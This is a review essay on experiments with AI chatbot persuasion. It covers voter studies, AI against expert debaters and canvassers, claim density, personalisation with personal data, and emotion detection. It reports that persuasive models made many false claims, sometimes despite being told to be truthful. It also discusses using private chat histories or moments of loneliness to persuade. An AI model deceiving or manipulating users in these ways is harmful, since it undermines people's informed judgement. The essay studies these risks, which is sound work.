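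To estimate what someone could achieve by combining these methods, the researchers used machine learning to find the 500 conversations whose settings were predicted to be most persuasive. These shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had initially disagreed.

### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could change voters' opinions of candidates shortly before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The researchers randomly assigned voters to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The American conversations lasted about six minutes, according to PsyPost.

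In the United States, talking to an AI model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Science in Poland reports that this was about four times the effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effect was nearly three times as large among more than 1,500 Canadians in the week before their 2025 election, and it also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the models discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. The smaller effect in the presidential race fits the earlier finding that individual advertisements did little to change views of Clinton and Trump.

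*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, points out that the models were better at winning over opponents than at strengthening existing support. This may be partly because opponents have more room to move on the scale. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political settings. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a review of this study and the British one, the political scientist Lisa Argyle described AI as "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive".

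### AI against skilled human persuaders

A chatbot that moves people 10 points might still be no more persuasive than a person in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares the two directly. In three of its four experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without knowing whether their partner was human or AI. A control group talked to an AI about something non-political. The researchers told the AI models to use information to argue their case, and gave most of the human persuaders strong reasons to do well, including prizes of up to £1,000.

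| Human persuaders | Background | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 online workers representative of the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | The best 87 of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |

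Although the debaters chose the policy proposals and did about eight hours of paid research before the experiment, AI was still more persuasive. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the human group.

The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up by bringing 43 of them back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The AI still led by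 4.1 points. When the researchers estimated an effect for each human persuader, the highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same analysis.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and began responding in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters.

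This result suggests that the AI's lead came from how much it could write and how quickly, rather than from a deeper understanding of the other person. The setup may also have put the human persuaders at a disadvantage, because the platform disabled copying and pasting and stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in paragraphs prepared earlier. The humans were also talking to strangers, and people may listen more to a friend or a doctor they trust.

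In the fourth experiment, the researchers measured donations instead of opinions. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and asked them to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain what individual donations achieve. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, relative to donations in the control group. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

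The donations were real, but giving away part of a small bonus is easier than giving from savings or signing up for monthly payments. The canvassers also had to persuade in writing, so they could not use their voices or facial expressions.

### Why older studies found no advantage

Earlier research mostly found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). An older and broader meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, covered 121 experiments. It found no difference between AI and human communicators in effects on attitudes or behaviour,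 but AI was less effective at changing people's intentions.

Many of those studies gave AI little chance to benefit from its speed. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the newer meta-analysis used a single fixed message, which a human can take hours to write. In a live conversation, a human has only a minute or two for each reply, while the AI needs almost no time.

Hölbling and colleagues found weak evidence that AI performs better relative to humans in conversations than with fixed messages. The difference appeared when they considered the type of model, the subject and the format together. But their statistical model had five explanatory variables and only 12 results to explain, so the pattern could easily disappear with more data. On its own, the format made no significant difference.

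The AI models have also improved. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than the models in the recent contests. One research group ran similar experiments with older and newer models, which is the closest thing to a test of whether better models explain the change. In the earlier experiments, conversations with Claude were about as persuasive as human campaign material. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) then tested newer models on 12,988 Americans. Conversations with AI increased the share who supported lower, in-state college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate increased it by 13.5 points.

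Even this does not prove that better models caused the change, because the researchers compared results from separate experiments. People also spent much more time with the AI, as the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation, while the video lasted no more than a minute. In a second experiment a few months later, Chen and colleagues tested even newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. This time every participant talked to a chatbot that argued against their existing view, so all of them had room to change sides. The effects were still not clearly larger than before, so rapid progress in mathematics or coding does not guarantee equally rapid progress in persuasion.

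Sample size may explain another disagreement. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues' study was much larger, so it could detect a difference of 3 or 4 points that a smaller experiment might miss.

### Is it the information that persuades?

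Hackenburg and colleagues think chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information. To test this, they measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims in about 91,000 conversations. In a sample they checked, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers.

The prompting strategies that produced more claims also tended to persuade more. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, and each extra claim went with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. With so few strategies, the correlation is very uncertain (95% interval 0.09 to 0.99). The pattern was similar in the contest with humans, where differences in the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The relationship was roughly logarithmic,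 so going from 20 claims to 40 adds about as much persuasion as going from 5 to 10. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

This correlation cannot show that the claims caused the persuasion. Conversations with more claims are usually longer, and the instruction to use facts may also have changed the models' tone, confidence or structure. The researchers found that persuasion was more closely associated with the number of claims than with the number of words, so length alone is a less likely explanation, but tone, confidence or structure could still explain the result.

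The speed limit gives stronger evidence because the researchers assigned it at random. It cut the AI's output from about 37 claims per conversation to about 12. People who talked to the slower AI rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and felt they had learned about 12 points less. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much. One would expect this pattern if the limit mainly reduced the information the AI gave.

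However, the limit also shortened every reply and added a wait of a minute and a half. Waiting may have made people lose interest, or given them time to think of objections they would not have had while reading a long, instant reply. The experiment therefore shows that length and speed together cause much of the AI's advantage. A test of claim density alone would have to change the number of claims while keeping length and timing the same.

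The number of claims also doesn't easily explain why the slowed AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The debaters' count rose by 54%, or 1.6 claims, after coaching, which implies that they then made only about 5 claims per conversation, while the AI made about 12. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or something else about the debaters may have made up the difference.

The reward model raises a similar problem. It added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which at 0.3 points per claim should have added about 0.35 points of persuasion, but the actual gain was 2.3 points. The reward model must also have been selecting for something else, such as clearer replies or claims more relevant to the person's objections.

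When Lin and colleagues stopped the model from citing facts and data in their Canadian study, its persuasive effect fell by more than half. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban might make a model worse at conversation overall, because it has to avoid the natural answer to many questions. The remaining effect shows that AI can persuade people without citing facts.

Chen and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence against the idea that chatbots persuade simply by giving people information. The researchers copied Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to use facts and found no overall benefit. GPT-5 raised support for the chatbot's position by 11.0 percentage points with the instruction and 20.4 without it. Across all the models, using more sources and numbers was not associated with a greater change of opinion. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a representative, had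 the strongest positive association, and openly arguing with the person had the strongest negative one.

Those associations have their own weakness, because a chatbot may propose a phone call only when the person already seems to agree, and may argue more with someone who is resisting. They also come from ratings of how prominent evidence was, not from counts of claims. Newer models may supply plenty of facts without being told to, so asking for more may add little. That could explain why the instruction did not help overall, but not why it reduced GPT-5's effect so much.

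An experiment with telephone calls shows that an AI's apparent gender can also affect how persuasive it is. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people spoke to lifelike AI agents that used the same prompt but had either a male or a female voice. The two voices were equally persuasive on average, but female voices were less persuasive when they took political positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes. The experiment does not show whether AI would be more persuasive than a human caller, because it compared AI voices only with one another.

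The evidence suggests that supplying many relevant claims quickly is an important reason chatbots persuade people, particularly on policy. But it is not the only reason, and telling a model to include more facts does not always make it more persuasive.

### Why false claims can persuade as well as true ones

Persuasion that relies on information can mislead people if the information is wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. However, 30% of the claims were inaccurate in the 500 conversations with the most persuasive settings.

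Several of the changes that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than its less persuasive predecessor. The reward model made open models more persuasive but lowered their accuracy by 2 percentage points. Training them to imitate good conversations improved their accuracy by 5 points but did not detectably increase their persuasiveness.

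The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one test, the researchers told a model to make up information, and it made a larger share of inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This was a weak test because the share rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all the versions of the chatbot gives better evidence. Among versions that made the same total number of claims, those that made more false ones were no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this study and the voter experiments, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, a model prompted to produce more claims runs out of well-established ones and adds false ones.

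False claims don't seem to be less persuasive than true ones. In the contest between AI and humans, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people felt they had learned as much from both. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Most people cannot check an unfamiliar statistic while chatting, so a false one can be just as persuasive. A large number of claims may also make a case look strong to someone who evaluates none of them.

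Persuasion based on factual claims is not always rational. Most people cannot assess thirty-seven claims in a conversation of about fifteen minutes, and if many of those claims are false, the persuasion works partly by deception, even if nobody intends it. In the voter experiments, models made false claims even when instructed to be truthful, and those supporting right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries. Human campaigners also mislead people. In the contest with humans, some AI models were more accurate than the human groups and others were far less accurate.

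### What this means for control through emotion

On political issues, instructing AI to tell moving stories or appeal to moral values was no more persuasive than instructing it to give evidence, which suggests that AI does not persuade people mainly by producing the right feeling. In Lin and colleagues' analysis of 27 persuasive techniques, supplying facts was one of the best predictors of success, while emotional appeals were less common and less persuasive. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that talking about policy also worked better than talking about the candidates' personalities.

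These findings are evidence against emotion being the main way the tested conversations changed minds, but they do not show that emotion is unimportant. The researchers compared instructions and styles of argument, and did not randomly assign people to feel angry, afraid or hopeful. Moving stories may also work better when told by a better storyteller than the models tested. Facts can persuade through emotion too. For example, a claim that crime has doubled in someone's town may persuade by frightening them.

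The donation experiment shows how hard it is to separate the effects of facts and emotion. The AI's instructions were about facts, yet people rated it above the canvassers for stirring their emotions and for all six other persuasive techniques the researchers asked about. People who have just decided to give money may rate whatever persuaded them highly, so these ratings can't identify which technique worked. The techniques that change people's opinions may also differ from those that persuade them to act, as in the petition experiments.

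These results are worrying because chatbots changed opinions without using a detailed profile of each person or deliberately trying to produce a chosen emotion. Laws that restricted only personal data and emotion detection would therefore leave much of their persuasive power intact. The results are also some reassurance about mind control, because this kind of persuasion needs the person's cooperation. Participants were paid and spent several minutes reading and replying, whereas someone who closes the chat after the first message will never see most of the AI's claims.

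## What personal data adds to AI persuasion

Chatbots can change people's opinions while knowing almost nothing about them. Many warnings about AI persuasion assume that personal data would make chatbots much more persuasive. The direct way to test this is to give a model the same goal with and without information about the person, and compare the results. Much of the evidence that personal data helps comes from other comparisons, which can overstate the effect of personalisation.

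### Evidence for a gain

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested whether GPT-3 and ChatGPT could write messages to suit a reader's psychology. The researchers used short prompts, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement "for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In the first two experiments, 591 people compared pairs of advertisements written for opposite ends of a personality trait. People who scored higher in openness, conscientiousness or extraversion tended to prefer the advertisement written for people high in that trait. Agreeableness made no detectable difference. Some participants knew that an AI had tailored the advertisements to different personalities, but this did not noticeably weaken their preference.

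The evidence was less consistent when the researchers asked about money. In one experiment, participants said they would pay $33 more for the iPhone in the advertisement aimed at extraverts for each standard deviation increase in their extraversion. But each participant had seen four advertisements for the same phone and may have compared them. In a later experiment, 320 people each saw only one iPhone advertisement and one speech about climate change. They still rated matching messages as more effective, but matching had no detectable effect on how much they said they would pay or donate.

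In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured how people's opinions changed in live debates. They assigned 900 people to argue for ten minutes with either GPT-4 or another person about questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

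When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would end up closer to their opponent's side were 81% higher than with human opponents who had no information. The 64.4% success rate mentioned earlier comes from the same comparison. Without the information, GPT-4's estimated advantage over humans was 22%, which could easily have been due to chance. Human opponents did not detectably benefit from the information.

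The paper originally concluded that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) fixed a calculation error on which that conclusion depended. The corrected estimate is still large, at 48.7% higher odds, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. Personal information may therefore have more than doubled the odds of persuasion or made no difference. Only the personalised version clearly beat human opponents, but this does not prove that it was more persuasive than the ordinary version.

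Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 debated in almost the same style with or without the personal information, including in its emotional tone and use of analytical language. If the information helped, it probably did so by changing which arguments GPT-4 chose.

### Evidence for little or no gain

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran a much larger test with static messages in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as their age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four political issues. Some participants received a message tailored to between one and nine of the facts they had given, others received a generic message written to be as persuasive as possible, and a control group received no message.

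The tailored messages moved people by 4.83 points on average and the generic ones by 6.20 points. The difference could have been due to chance, but a large benefit from tailoring is unlikely, because the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8 points for the gain. Each additional personal attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant.

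Hackenburg and Margetts offer three possible explanations. The best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe. Or its training may have led it to treat all Democrats or all older women as alike, making its messages seem stereotyped. The first explanation would limit all future models, but a better model could overcome the other two problems by understanding people more accurately.

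Conversations might give a model more opportunity to use what it knows. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their large study of British adults, using three methods:

- **Instructions:** the model received the participant's starting position on the issue, from 0 to 100, and their written reasons for it.
- **Training on examples:** the researchers trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's starting position, reasons and nine other facts. These included age, party, trust in AI and how important the issue was to them.
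- **A personalised reward model:** the reward model used the same information when it chose between draft replies.

Across all three methods, personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The gain is probably real, but it is less than a fifth of the 2.3 points that came from telling models to use facts and evidence.

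The chatbots without this information still learned something about each participant, because people explained their views and raised objections as they talked. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what background information added to an ordinary conversation. The total effect of adapting to the other person could be much larger.

Some earlier experiments could not separate the effect of personalisation from that of everything else a chatbot did. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) cite the voter experiments by Lin and colleagues as an example. An analysis of three of those experiments ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy, but a fourth compared people who received personalised answers with people who did not, and found no significant difference. In an experiment on conspiracy beliefs by Costello and colleagues, every persuasive conversation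 was personalised, so the results cannot show how much personalisation contributed.

### Why beating a mismatched message proves little

Hackenburg and Margetts also gave some participants messages tailored to attributes they did not have. This technique, called false personalisation, tests whether a tailored message works because it fits its reader or for some other reason. The results on support for NATO show why researchers also need a generic message.

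| Message | Effect on NATO issue, in points | Average effect across four issues, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the reader's real attributes | 5.62 | 4.83 |
| Tailored to false attributes | 0.96 | 3.12 |
| Generic | 8.37 | 6.20 |

On NATO, correctly tailored messages beat falsely tailored ones by 4.66 points but did 2.75 points worse than the generic message, so a campaign would have done better to ignore the personal data. As in the earlier targeting calculations, comparing only matched and mismatched messages would have missed this, because that comparison mainly measures how much incorrect tailoring can weaken a message.

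Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested all three kinds of message in two experiments on charitable giving. They sorted 1,300 Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw six short social media posts, each for a different cancer charity, and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. The falsely personalised posts were meant for someone very different from the participant. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for young, non-religious, left-leaning women.

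In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, they received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalised ones. The gain over generic posts was about a quarter of a cent per post. That figure covers posts written by both people and AI, so it does not show how well AI used the information. The AI posts were the same in both experiments, so better tailoring by the model cannot explain why a gain appeared only in the second.

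The ratings of the AI posts repeat the pattern from the NATO messages. In the second experiment, people rated the personalised posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, the falsely personalised ones 4.55 and the generic ones 4.94. Personal data helped only in comparison with the wrong data. The donation results are also limited because the six posts competed for the same ten cents, so a post could draw money from another charity without increasing the total anyone gave.

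This weakness affects much of the evidence from Matz and colleagues. Six of their seven experiments compared messages written for different psychological profiles and included no generic message. In the seventh, ChatGPT wrote an advertisement for each participant's most distinctive trait, and the researchers compared it with one picked at random from five generic advertisements. They count this as further evidence for personalisation, but their generic prompts simply asked for "a short ad", and a real campaign would try several generic advertisements and use the best.

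*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested one-line phone advertisements that GPT-3.5 wrote for people high in openness or neuroticism, comparing each advertisement's intended readers with other readers. After reading the advertisement aimed at them, people high in openness rated the phone 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 among other readers. But people who enjoy new things may be keener on a new phone whatever the advertisement says. The advertisement for people high in neuroticism had no detectable advantage among them, and their average intention to buy was slightly lower than that of other readers.

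The researchers then tested AI-made advertisements that used no personal data and relied on broad appeals, such as expert endorsement or popularity. When 800 people chose between these and human-made advertisements, they preferred the AI version 59% of the time. The AI advertisements did best when they appealed to authority and had no clear advantage when they appealed to scarcity. This shows that an advertiser can get good results from AI without knowing anything about the viewer. It doesn't show that broad appeals work better than personal ones, because the second experiment also used newer models than the first and added AI-generated images.

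### Chatbots that use a person's background

A chatbot can also use personal information openly, by referring to a user's work or recalling earlier conversations. Yazan and colleagues tested references to users' work with 407 British adults, who had to decide whether an invented city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants read experts' advice to approve the budget and then talked to a chatbot that argued against it.

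The chatbot made the same arguments to everyone, but for some people it explained them with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, and told them it was doing so. It also used a warm tone, praise and emojis with some participants. The researchers measured on a 100-point scale how far people's confidence in the experts fell.

The neutral chatbot that used no personal information was the most persuasive. Adding either personal references or warmth reduced its effect by about 7 points, while a chatbot with both was about as persuasive as the neutral one. Personalised replies were about 21 words longer, and Yazan and colleagues suggest that the extra analogies may have diluted the arguments. The tailoring may instead have made people suspect an attempt to persuade them.

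The chatbot's style had no detectable effect on decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. People might behave differently in a real decision with personal consequences. The experiment also tested a narrow kind of personalisation, because the chatbot changed how it explained the arguments but could not tailor which arguments it used to each person.

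In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 participants discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the chatbot had no information about them beyond the current conversation. Another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and habits.

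Most outcomes did not differ between the versions. Participants felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent as the days passed, whether or not it had information about them. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were about 0.4 standard deviations less willing to follow its advice than other participants, although willingness grew over time in every group. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too soon may feel intrusive. But in the first session, the version with memory had no earlier conversations to draw on. Since both personalised versions had the same instructions to tailor their replies, those instructions may have caused the difference.

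Memory may have had some influence by the end. In a separate task, the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, some plausible and some impossible. People who had used the version with memory accepted, on average, about half a plausible suggestion more than the control group, but no more of the impossible ones. The difference in plausible suggestions came from an exploratory analysis with many comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The amount of personal information people revealed also grew faster with the memory version, though this result was exploratory too. If later studies confirm it, memory could help a system gather more data even when it doesn't make the system more persuasive.

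The chatbot in this study gave advice, and the researchers had not told it to persuade users of a particular opinion. The results are therefore better evidence about trust and reliance than about what a chatbot could do with the same memories if it were trying to persuade.

Personalised images can also influence people by showing them a future version of themselves. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) used AI to put participants' faces on videos of fitter people exercising. In a one-week trial with 28 people, those who watched the videos improved more than a control group at crunches, but not reliably at wall-sits. Motivational messages in a clone of the participant's voice had no clear benefit. In a four-week trial with 31 people, the video group maintained better performance, but its improvement slowed after two weeks.

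Only 15 participants remained at the end of the longer trial, so it provides little evidence about lasting effects. It also cannot isolate the benefit of seeing one's own face, because the control group received instructions from researchers and no video, and watching anyone demonstrate the exercises might have helped.

### Why the studies disagree

The main studies differ in five ways that could explain their results.

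| Study | What the model knew | What researchers compared it with | Format | Main outcome | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | One psychological trait or value | Mostly messages for other profiles | Static | Mostly ratings of messages | 1,788 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Human opponents, and GPT-4 without the facts | Debate | Change in agreement | 900 |
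| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | Generic and falsely personalised messages | Static | Attitude | 8,587 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Starting view and reasons, often with nine other facts | Chatbots without the information | Dialogue | Attitude | 76,977 |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | Generic and falsely personalised posts | Static | Donations and ratings | 1,300 |
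| Yazan and colleagues | Work or studies, and hobbies | The same arguments without personal references | Dialogue | Confidence in experts, and a decision | 407 |

The amount of information does not explain the pattern. Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 only six basic facts and estimated a large gain, while Hackenburg and colleagues provided people's own reasons for their views and found a small one. The kind of information could still matter, since knowing someone's personality might help an AI sell them a phone but not change their mind about taxes.

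Personalised messages show the most consistent gains when researchers compare them with messages written for somebody else. These gains shrink or become uncertain when the alternative is a competent generic message. Caffier and colleagues mention an even weaker comparison in earlier research on charitable giving, where the control group had a non-personalised conversation about an unrelated subject. Such a study can show that a personalised conversation works, but cannot separate the effect of personalisation from that of the appeal itself.

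Results also depend on which outcome a study measures, since a message can earn higher ratings without changing more minds. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people in the first experiments rated ten real Facebook advertisements, and a closer match with their openness to experience predicted higher ratings. These experiments did not measure whether the matching advertisements changed more opinions. When Matz and colleagues measured both ratings and willingness to pay in their most careful comparison, they found a clear effect only on ratings.

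A conversation should in theory favour personalisation, because a model can use what it knows about a person at every turn. But a model without background data can also learn about the person during the conversation, which may reduce the advantage of having that data from the start. This may help explain why the two dialogue studies that measured political opinions had different results. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each of three rounds, so it could learn little about its opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed up to ten exchanges, which may have made the background information less useful. No one has tested this explanation by giving models the same personal data in conversations of different lengths.

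Sample size may account for much of the remaining disagreement. If answers have a standard deviation of 15 points after researchers allow for people's starting views, an experiment needs about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3 points, and about 19,000 in each group for the same chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. Salvi and colleagues had 150 people debate each version of GPT-4. An experiment of that size can easily miss a small gain, and when it does find a statistically significant one, the estimate is likely to be too high.

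These studies therefore conflict less than their headline results make it seem. A gain of half a point is within the uncertainty of Hackenburg and Margetts' result, and a small gain is also consistent with Salvi and colleagues' corrected result. The large study gives the best estimate for political conversations because it measured changes in attitude, used a fair comparison and had enough participants to detect a small effect. It is a weaker guide to shopping, fundraising or personal advice, where people's tastes and circumstances may matter more.

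### Would richer data make a difference?

A popular chatbot may hold years of a user's private conversations about illness, money, work and relationships. None of these experiments gave the AI comparable data. The longest memory in the five-day study covered four earlier sessions, and the other models worked from a few facts, a questionnaire or a short explanation of someone's views.

The main reason to think that existing results understate the risk is that tailoring to personality and moral values might work better than tailoring to demographics. According to Yazan and colleagues, the psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that tailoring to someone's demographics should not help if those facts matter little to that person. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their result does not rule out AI benefiting from personalisation. They described the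 result as a possible lower bound and expected other studies to find an advantage.

A long history could also reveal things that demographics and personality tests miss. It might include the objection that stopped someone from changing their mind last year, or the name of the friend whose judgement they trust. A system could use it to decide which issue to raise, when to raise it and how to phrase the argument. Reaching someone when they are lonely or worried about money might matter more than the wording. The experiments could not detect such an advantage because the researchers chose the subject and the time.

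There are also good reasons to doubt that more data would help much. Hackenburg and colleagues' models already had some of the most relevant information available: what each person thought about the issue and why. An old conversation about holidays or a broken boiler is unlikely to be more useful than that in a debate about immigration. A person who cares about the subject will also usually reveal their main objections within a few minutes.

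More data also gives a model more chances to make mistakes. People change their minds, ask questions on behalf of relatives and try out views they do not hold. A model that draws the wrong conclusion may in effect send a falsely personalised message, which did worse than a generic one in several of these tests. Even correct information can backfire if people notice that a chatbot is using it to influence them. And if the strongest argument is much the same for everyone, perfect knowledge of each person would add little.

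A direct test would give the same persuasive model a participant's real chat history, a stranger's history or none. The researchers would need to let the model choose its arguments and timing in at least some conversations, then measure what people believed and did weeks later. Participants would have to hand over some of their most private data, and the experiment would need tens of thousands of them to detect a gain as small as the one in the British study.

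## Detecting a person's emotions and producing chosen ones

The personal data in those experiments described fairly stable things, such as someone's age, job or views. A person's emotional state can change within a minute. Researchers often describe it by valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how calm or excited the person is). Software that could follow these changes might choose a better moment or tone for its message. The strongest version of the mind-control claim also requires software to produce a particular feeling on demand.

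### What each signal measures

No sensor records a feeling directly. Software measures something that tends to change with feelings and estimates the feeling from that.

| Signal | What software measures | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, phrasing and punctuation | Sarcasm, politeness, quotation |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness, speed and pauses | Accent, illness, background noise |
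| Face | Movements of the brows, eyes, cheeks and mouth | Polite smiles, concentration, poor lighting |
| Heart rate | Pulse, often from light shone on the skin | Exercise, talking, caffeine |
| Pupils | Diameter, from a camera near the eye | Brightness, mental effort |

Developers usually pay people to label the emotion in thousands of examples of text, voices or faces, then train a model to predict the labels. The model therefore learns how a person's emotions seem to others, which may differ from what the person feels.

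Face-reading software may also detect individual facial movements first, then convert combinations of them into emotions. Raised cheeks with raised lip corners, for example, count as happiness. To label the movements, many researchers use the Facial Action Coding System, a numbered list of visible movements that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978.

Heart rate and pupil size can suggest that someone is excited or making an effort, but they may be much the same in fear and delight. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and found no bodily measure, alone or in combination, that reliably identifies a particular emotion. When people are angry, they may sweat more, less or the same amount, and sweating also increases during many other emotions.

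### Do faces show what people feel?

The review mainly challenged the belief that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (2026) traces this idea to research by Ekman and Friesen, who asked people from different cultures to match photographs of faces to emotion words. They found strong agreement on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Technology companies built products on the idea, and Microsoft told customers that particular expressions communicated these emotions universally.

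Facial expressions can identify emotions only if, for example, angry people usually scowl and most scowling people are angry. Barrett and colleagues found only weak support for the first condition. They cite an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people showed the expected expression in about 22% of emotional episodes. The correlation between the strength of the expression and measures of the emotion was 0.31. Most studies had not tested the second condition, because they did not report how often the expression appeared without the emotion.

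Facial expressions can depend more on the social situation than on what a person feels. In one study of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only eight showed the cheek-raising smile that supposedly reveals genuine happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. People from different cultures can also interpret the same expression differently. Many Westerners see fear in a wide-eyed, gasping face, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see a threat.

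Other researchers think this account is too pessimistic. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average effect of only 0.13 for complete expressions, and concluded that emotions and their predicted expressions are not meaningfully associated. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply, reports that the same data showed an association up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology.

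An association that is large by the standards of social psychology can still predict one person's emotion poorly. With a correlation of 0.31, and under the same assumptions as the earlier personality table, software that measured every facial movement perfectly would still place someone on the correct side of the average for an emotion only about 60% of the time.

In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) argued that earlier studies had considered too few emotions and relied too heavily on stereotyped expressions. Cowen works for Hume AI, which develops emotion-reading software. The researchers collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos of subjects such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. From viewers' reports of what they felt, the researchers identified 21 distinct kinds of emotional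 experience. Facial reactions helped predict at least 12 of them.

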